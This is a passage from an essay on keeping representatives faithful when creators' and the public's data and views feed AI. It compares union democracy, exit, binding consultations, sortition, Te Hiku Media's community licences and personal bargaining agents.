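How well this works depends on what the model knows about the person. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as if it were each of them. On a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulated answers matched the real ones 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The method still required a long interview with every participant.

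Telling a model to answer as a typical member of a group is much cheaper than asking its members. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared such answers from four models with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. The models often described a group as outsiders see it, and made its members sound more alike than they are. Newer models may imitate groups better, but an average member is a poor substitute for a group whose members disagree, as people did in all five countries in Meta's study.

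Even an accurate simulation gives people less influence than a survey does. Real participants can complain about a misleading question, tell a journalist about it or refuse to answer, while a simulated person does none of this unless the developer allows it. The people it imitates usually haven't authorized it and may not know it exists. An AI representative that someone has chosen is easier to defend, because that person can read what it said and correct it. But people won't know when it has misrepresented them unless they check its answers, and if they have to check them all, they save little time.

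## Designs meant to keep representatives faithful

Few people have time to check every decision that a union, a publisher or an AI representative makes for them, so they need other safeguards to keep their representatives faithful. Sometimes the state provides these safeguards. A judge cut the lawyers' fees in the Anthropic settlement, lawmakers gave performers payments they cannot sign away, and English courts can make a trustee hand over a secret commission. Other designs rely on rivals for office, the threat of leaving, promises made in advance, selection by lot, contracts or software. For example, an opposition party in a union can help members remove a captured leader, but it cannot make an AI developer negotiate.

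### Rivals for office

Michels predicted that officials would come to control any large organisation. The International Typographical Union (ITU), which represented printers in the United States and Canada, seemed to prove him wrong. Two permanent political parties competed for its national offices, and members regularly voted out the party in power.

Seymour Martin Lipset first wrote about the ITU as a student in 1943, and later studied it with Martin Trow and James Coleman for their book *Union Democracy* (1956). Lipset (1988) recalled that they surveyed ordinary members, the chairmen of print shops and the leaders of both parties in New York. The basic sample had only 434 men. The researchers picked shops first and then people within them, so they could compare similar men in different surroundings, such as large and small shops.

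A second party helps with the problem Michels considered hardest, that officials know more than members. The party out of office has its own experts and a good reason to publicise the officials' mistakes, so members can follow the argument between the two sides without studying the accounts.

Lipset, Trow and Coleman found that several conditions sustained this system. Independent local unions had founded the ITU and guarded their autonomy. Many printers worked at night, so they socialised with one another and formed clubs where members learned to run things. Officers earned little more than skilled printers, so losing an election meant going back to a decent job. By contrast, Strauss (1991) points out in a review chapter, also titled *Union Democracy*, that an unskilled worker who becomes a full-time officer may gain a much higher standard of living and will fight to keep it.

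It is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most. AcaWiki's summary of *Union democracy* notes that the study mostly compared two factors at a time and that its lessons may not apply beyond the ITU. The system was rare. Using a strict definition, Strauss found only one other in the research literature, in a 13,000-member branch of an Australian ironworkers' union. The ITU's own democracy later declined, partly because many small locals merged. Another cause was a split between typographers, whose jobs were disappearing, and mailers, who had lower status but more security.

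Competition for office also protects only the people who can vote. The ITU failed Strauss's test of whether women and minorities had access to the union. New Politics' *Union Democracy and the U.S. Labor Bureaucracy* describes a faction in a woodworkers' union that undermined the national office's attempts to organise Southern workers, most of whom were Black. Similarly, two parties in a newspaper union could compete to win the most AI money for staff writers while both ignored freelancers.

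Few associations of authors or artists could support two permanent parties. Strauss proposes a more modest standard, that members can easily oppose their leaders. An association could meet it by giving challengers space in its newsletter, or by electing board members from separate districts so that one faction is less likely to win every seat. SAG-AFTRA already has organised slates. Its 2021 presidential election was close, with Fran Drescher winning about 52% of the vote, but Sean Astin won about 79% in 2025.

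Factions take up time and can divide a union during a strike. Some scholars Strauss cites think members have lost more from poor administration than from corruption or a lack of democracy. Strauss disagrees, partly because members who have a say are more willing to make sacrifices in a strike. If so, internal democracy may also reduce powerlessness a little, although its main use is against capture.

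### Leaving when the data stays behind

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). A credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective, but easy exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality may go first. In Hirschman's example, dissatisfied customers of the Nigerian railways could switch to lorries. The railways therefore lost the people most likely to demand improvements, while public money protected managers from the lost revenue.

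The same could happen to a collecting society, where exit is a remedy for capture but can leave the remaining members even less powerful. If the best-selling authors leave over a poor AI deal, those who stay have fewer effective critics among them and a less valuable catalogue to withhold.

It is also less useful once a developer has trained a model on a member's book. The only certain way to remove the book's influence is to retrain the model without it, which no developer would do for one author. Researchers in machine unlearning have looked for methods that need less computation. One method divides the training data into parts and trains a model on each. With 20 parts, removing a book means retraining only one model. But a developer would have to build its system this way from the start, and each model would learn from much less data.

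Leaving still matters if the developer needs something more from the member, such as new articles or permission to train the next model. Suppose 10,000 photographers belong to an association that can sign one of two deals. The first pays $10 million for permanent rights to train on their pictures. The second pays $2.5 million for each new model, which adds up to the same amount after four models. If half the photographers leave after the first payment, the managers lose nothing under the first deal, but under the second the next payment might fall to $1.25 million. That gives the managers a reason to keep members happy.

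Regulators can sometimes extend exit to models that have already been trained. Because Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about how it used their photos, the FTC required it in 2021 to delete facial recognition models it had built with them. If some contributors simply changed their minds, regulators would find it much harder to justify deleting a general-purpose model that millions of people use. For most people, then, leaving has a real effect only if their representative has negotiated a licence that expires or covers one model at a time.

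### Promises made before a consultation

Participants in a consultation have a different problem, since the developer can ignore their views even if the organisers report them faithfully. One remedy is for the developer to commit itself before it knows the answer. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues define six "Democracy Levels" by how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over. In this table's examples, a hypothetical developer asks 1,000 people how far its chatbot may tailor political messages to particular voters.

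| Level | Role of the public process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Staff write the rule |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The panel makes recommendations, and staff use them as they wish |
| 2 | Writes the decision | The panel's rule takes effect unless staff change or veto it in a way they announced beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Staff have no veto, but a process agreed beforehand can find the rule infeasible |
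| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets before every major model release |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

If the developer promises to "take the results seriously" and its staff later choose which ones to adopt, the consultation is at Level 1, however many people take part. It would reach Level 2 if the developer announced beforehand that the panel's rule would take effect within 90 days unless staff showed in writing that it was illegal or would cause a harm on a published list. Staff could still veto a rule for safety, but not merely because they disliked it.

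Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at Level 1, and say Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution arguably belongs there too. Anthropic could have reached Level 2 by deciding in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's statements. OpenAI's 2025 survey also fits Level 1 because its staff chose among the proposals afterwards.

The levels measure how much power people have, not whether they represent the public. The paper puts the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts on its social networks, at Level 4 because the board's rulings bind the company. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's advice on wider policy is only at Level 1. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against moving up the levels when participants are badly informed or easy to manipulate, since the organisation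 could bind itself to a poor decision. Binding the developer to a rule for a limited period, such as two years, reduces this risk.

Facebook's experiment with user votes shows how a company can promise to follow a vote but require so much turnout that the result never binds it. In 2009, Facebook promised a vote on any change to its terms that attracted more than 7,000 comments, and said it would follow the result if 30% of active users took part. As written, this was close to Level 4. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, 88% of them against changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if roughly 300 million had voted, and the company went ahead with the changes.

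A commitment made in advance is the most direct way to give a consultation power, provided the commitment's conditions can be met and somebody can enforce it. For example, a developer could sign a contract with an independent body that has the right to sue. There is little evidence yet on how well this would work for AI. Ovadya and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test whether consultations at higher levels lead to better rules.

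### Choosing people by lot

Many of the consultations Ovadya and colleagues have in mind select participants at random. Organisers typically invite people at random addresses and then, from those who accept, draw a group that matches the population by age, sex and region. Members study the subject, hear from experts, discuss it and vote.

Random selection helps prevent capture because members do not campaign for their seats and cannot keep them, so they have no career to protect. Developers also cannot spend years building relationships with members before they are chosen. Random selection also reaches people who would never stand for office. In Ireland, politicians had long avoided the question of abortion, but in 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising it. The following year, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution.

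A random group can still leave people out. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, the chance that a purely random panel of 100 includes none of its members is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Organisers can reserve places for a minority, but only if they know which minorities matter. People who decline the invitation are a bigger problem. If organisers invite 10,000 people and 500 accept, the panel may match the population by age and region, but all its members come from the 5% who were willing to spend several weekends on the subject.

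Whoever runs the draw also has to do it honestly. In 2018, the Irish assembly removed seven replacement members after learning that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. All seven had joined after the assembly finished its work on abortion.

Control over a panel's agenda matters more than control over the random selection of its members. Whoever organises the panel normally writes the question, picks the experts and prepares the briefing material, and members who meet for a few weekends have little time to find out what is missing. German-speaking Belgium has addressed this since 2019 by having a standing council of 24 citizens choose the subjects for its randomly selected assemblies. The regional parliament can reject the assemblies' recommendations but must explain why.

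The organiser also decides what happens to a panel's proposals. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly selected people to propose climate policies for France and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". Of the group's 149 proposals, Macron rejected three almost immediately, and the government weakened others before they became law. A random panel therefore remains powerless unless the organiser's commitments are enforceable.

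This design could also help with secret licences. A collecting society could draw 30 members by lot, let them confidentially read its contract with a developer, and publish whether they thought the terms were fair. The members would need an adviser whom neither the society nor the developer had chosen. The 30 members could not make the developer pay more, but writers would no longer have to rely entirely on the managers' word, and the price could stay private.

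### A licence that a community controls

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that kept control of its language recordings, shows how a community can make decisions about its data as a group. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand collectively own the broadcaster, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). To build speech recognition for Māori, it invited community groups to compete for a $5,000 prize by reading sentences aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that people took part for more than the prize. Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings while the speakers kept ownership.

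Te Hiku's staff decide who may use the recordings. Outside data scientists must ask before they try something new, and the staff judge the request by the organisation's stated values. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku has let some researchers go because they "just want access to our data". Te Hiku has also turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise the data, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023).

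These rules appear in the Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. An organisation that wants the recordings must respect Māori values, stay within the speakers' consent and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. A separate licence covers the software that lets outside developers use Te Hiku's language tools. It bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Developers must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access.

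The licences treat data from organisations and individuals differently. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, an organisation that sends recordings through the software remains their guardian. But when an individual uses Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian and may use the recordings to improve its models. It promises to use them only in ways that fit its values and help the language. This resembles trusteeship more than democracy, since users rely on Te Hiku Media to interpret the promise.

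Te Hiku also accepts limits on its use of other people's recordings. When it wanted to train on old programmes from the public broadcaster RNZ, the archive that holds them first consulted Māori communities. The three organisations then agreed that nobody would profit from the access and that Te Hiku would use only material that had already been broadcast and carried no restrictions. It cannot reuse the recordings for anything else.

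The licences are hard to enforce against outsiders because a contract binds only those who sign it. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise a group's right to privacy, so Kukutai thinks Māori communities themselves may be the best defence. As of 2022, no other organisation had used the data licence, and the Pulitzer Center reported doubts about whether it was enforceable. Te Hiku's strongest protection is physical control of its archive. It built its own website for the archive instead of uploading it to YouTube or Facebook, so outsiders have to ask for access.

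That control does not cover Māori speech elsewhere on the web, so Te Hiku cannot stop AI systems from learning the language even if it refuses to license its recordings. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Chandran, more than four times what Te Hiku's competition collected. Willison (2023) quotes Te Hiku's language team asking who had given developers the right to build on such material. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity can also write fluent Māori.

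A community licence can also put one organisation in charge of a language that belongs to many people. Te Hiku Media states that nobody may use its transcription tool to build Māori datasets or language models, a ban that would also apply to other Māori groups. The ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru argues that Māori people have commercialised the language themselves, for example through an online dictionary that charges users, and that nobody objects until this directly threatens a Māori business. There is no evidence that Te Hiku has abused its position, but speakers outside its five tribes have no obvious way to overrule it.

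The best argument for this design is that people can refuse a large company and still have the technology. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for one Māori dialect from less than eight hours of recordings. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell it from the real speaker, they were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Keegan does not plan to release the voice publicly and is discussing guardianship with the speaker's three tribes.

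But independence costs money. Google gave the Waikato project an unconditional grant, and a local company donated a year of hosting. Te Hiku's language programme has seven years of government funding, starting in 2020. A small language group without similar support might have to choose between a large company's terms and having no speech technology.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

A personal AI agent could give people a representative of their own without requiring them to agree with a community or elect officers. *The Problem of Social Cost*, a 1960 article by economist Ronald Coase, explains why this might matter. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people can trade until no further deal would benefit both sides. In practice, bargaining is expensive, so many worthwhile deals never happen. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) explores how advanced AI could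 change this. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) apply the idea to creative work in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*. In their example, a novelist called Alice has an agent that holds her writings and her rules for using them. She might allow non-commercial text mining for free and charge $0.10 for commercial use. When a developer's agent asks for a passage, Alice's agent checks the request against her rules, and the two agents either agree on terms or end the negotiation. This could happen in a fraction of a second without Alice noticing.

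Cheap bargaining would remove one of the main reasons for having an intermediary. If an agent could arrange a $10 licence for ten cents, its owner would keep $9.90. People whom collecting societies and publishers now exclude could also take part.

But a cheap contract does not make Alice's novel any more valuable to the developer, so her agent may have to accept whatever the developer offers. The agent also has nothing to sell if the developer already has a copy and the law lets it train without permission. Jurcys and Fenwick's scheme therefore assumes that works are private by default and that technical barriers keep out anyone who has not agreed to the terms. They accept that agents would not replace existing intermediaries such as collecting societies, which could supply their members with ready-made agents.

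Agents could increase creators' power by refusing offers together, but that might break competition law. Jurcys and Fenwick list collusion as one of three ways a market of agents could fail, along with conflict and miscoordination, where agents miss a deal that would suit both sides. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, accusing it of helping competing landlords raise rents through its pricing software. A company whose agents set prices for competing writers could face a similar case.

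A more basic problem is that somebody has to supply the agent, and the supplier chooses the default settings, which most people leave alone. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, predicts that companies will design agents and make money from them, and that much will depend on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. The chapter takes the consumer's point of view, but the same applies to a writer.

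Suppose a million writers use the same agent, 900,000 of them keep its default price, and each receives 1,000 paid requests a year. The agent's supplier would in effect be a collecting society for those 900,000 writers, but one without elections. If it cut the default from ten cents per request to five, each of them would lose $50 a year and the developers would save $45 million. The developers could pay the supplier $5 million for the change and still save $40 million, while few writers would investigate a loss of $50. Olson and Stigler described this same imbalance.

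Sayash Kapoor and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). A platform agent serves the company that runs it and could watch nearly everything its user does. An agent advocate puts the user's interests first. It could block surveillance, help its user move to another platform, coordinate with other people's agents, and decide whether an article is worth its price. However, someone has to pay for the computing, and a supplier that begins as an advocate may later sell advertising or accept commissions.

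Platforms can also refuse to deal with outside agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity to stop the agent in its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon for users. Amazon has legitimate security concerns, but it also has its own shopping assistant. If platforms can admit only the agents they approve, users may be left with the platforms' own agents even if they would prefer others.

Agents may also bargain badly without any conflict of interest. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested AI agents in a simulated market. The agents often accepted the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. Newer models may do better, but an owner who sees only the final deal cannot tell whether the agent missed a better one.

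The working systems of 2026 do much less than these proposals call for. Jurcys and Fenwick each have a chatbot trained on their own publications, and they share these chatbots with students and social media followers. The chatbots answer questions, but when Jurcys and Fenwick described them in April, they did not yet charge users or negotiate licences. Cloudflare's trial system can automatically quote a price to a crawler, but it acts for the website's owner rather than the writer.

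A few measures would make personal agents easier to trust. Users could pay for the agent themselves, and the law could ban suppliers from taking money from the other side. Independent testers could give several agents the same work to sell and publish the results. Users would also need the right to take their settings and records of past deals to another supplier. These measures mostly address capture. Even with all of them in place, an agent would still need the backing of a law or a joint refusal to make a large developer listen.

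### The designs compared

The table shows how each design, including the three that rely on courts or legislation, affects the answers to the questions about money, refusal, terms and leaving. "No change" means that the design by itself does not affect the answer.

| Design | Who gets the money? | Who can refuse? | Who sees the terms? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival parties | Depends on the leaders | Leaders, whom members can replace | Rivals have a reason to expose them | No change |
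| Licences that expire | Depends on the deal | Members, for future models | No change | Members, but past training remains |
| Binding consultation | No change | Participants, on the question asked | Everyone, if the promise is public | People affected by the model cannot |
| Selection by lot | No change | The panel, if its decision binds | The panel | Panel members, but not others affected |
| Te Hiku's licences | Māori communities, if users comply | Te Hiku, for its own recordings | Anyone can read the licences | Unclear for individual speakers |
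| Personal agents | The user, after the supplier's cut | The user, within the law | The user, if the agent reports them | Users who can move their records |
| Court review of fees | Members, after the approved fee | Members who opt out | The public, through court records | Members, before the deadline |
| Payments nobody can sign away | Creators get a guaranteed share | Usually the rights owner | No change | No change |
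| Trustees' duty of loyalty | Depends on the trust's terms | Trustees | Beneficiaries can ask for accounts | Depends on the trust's terms |
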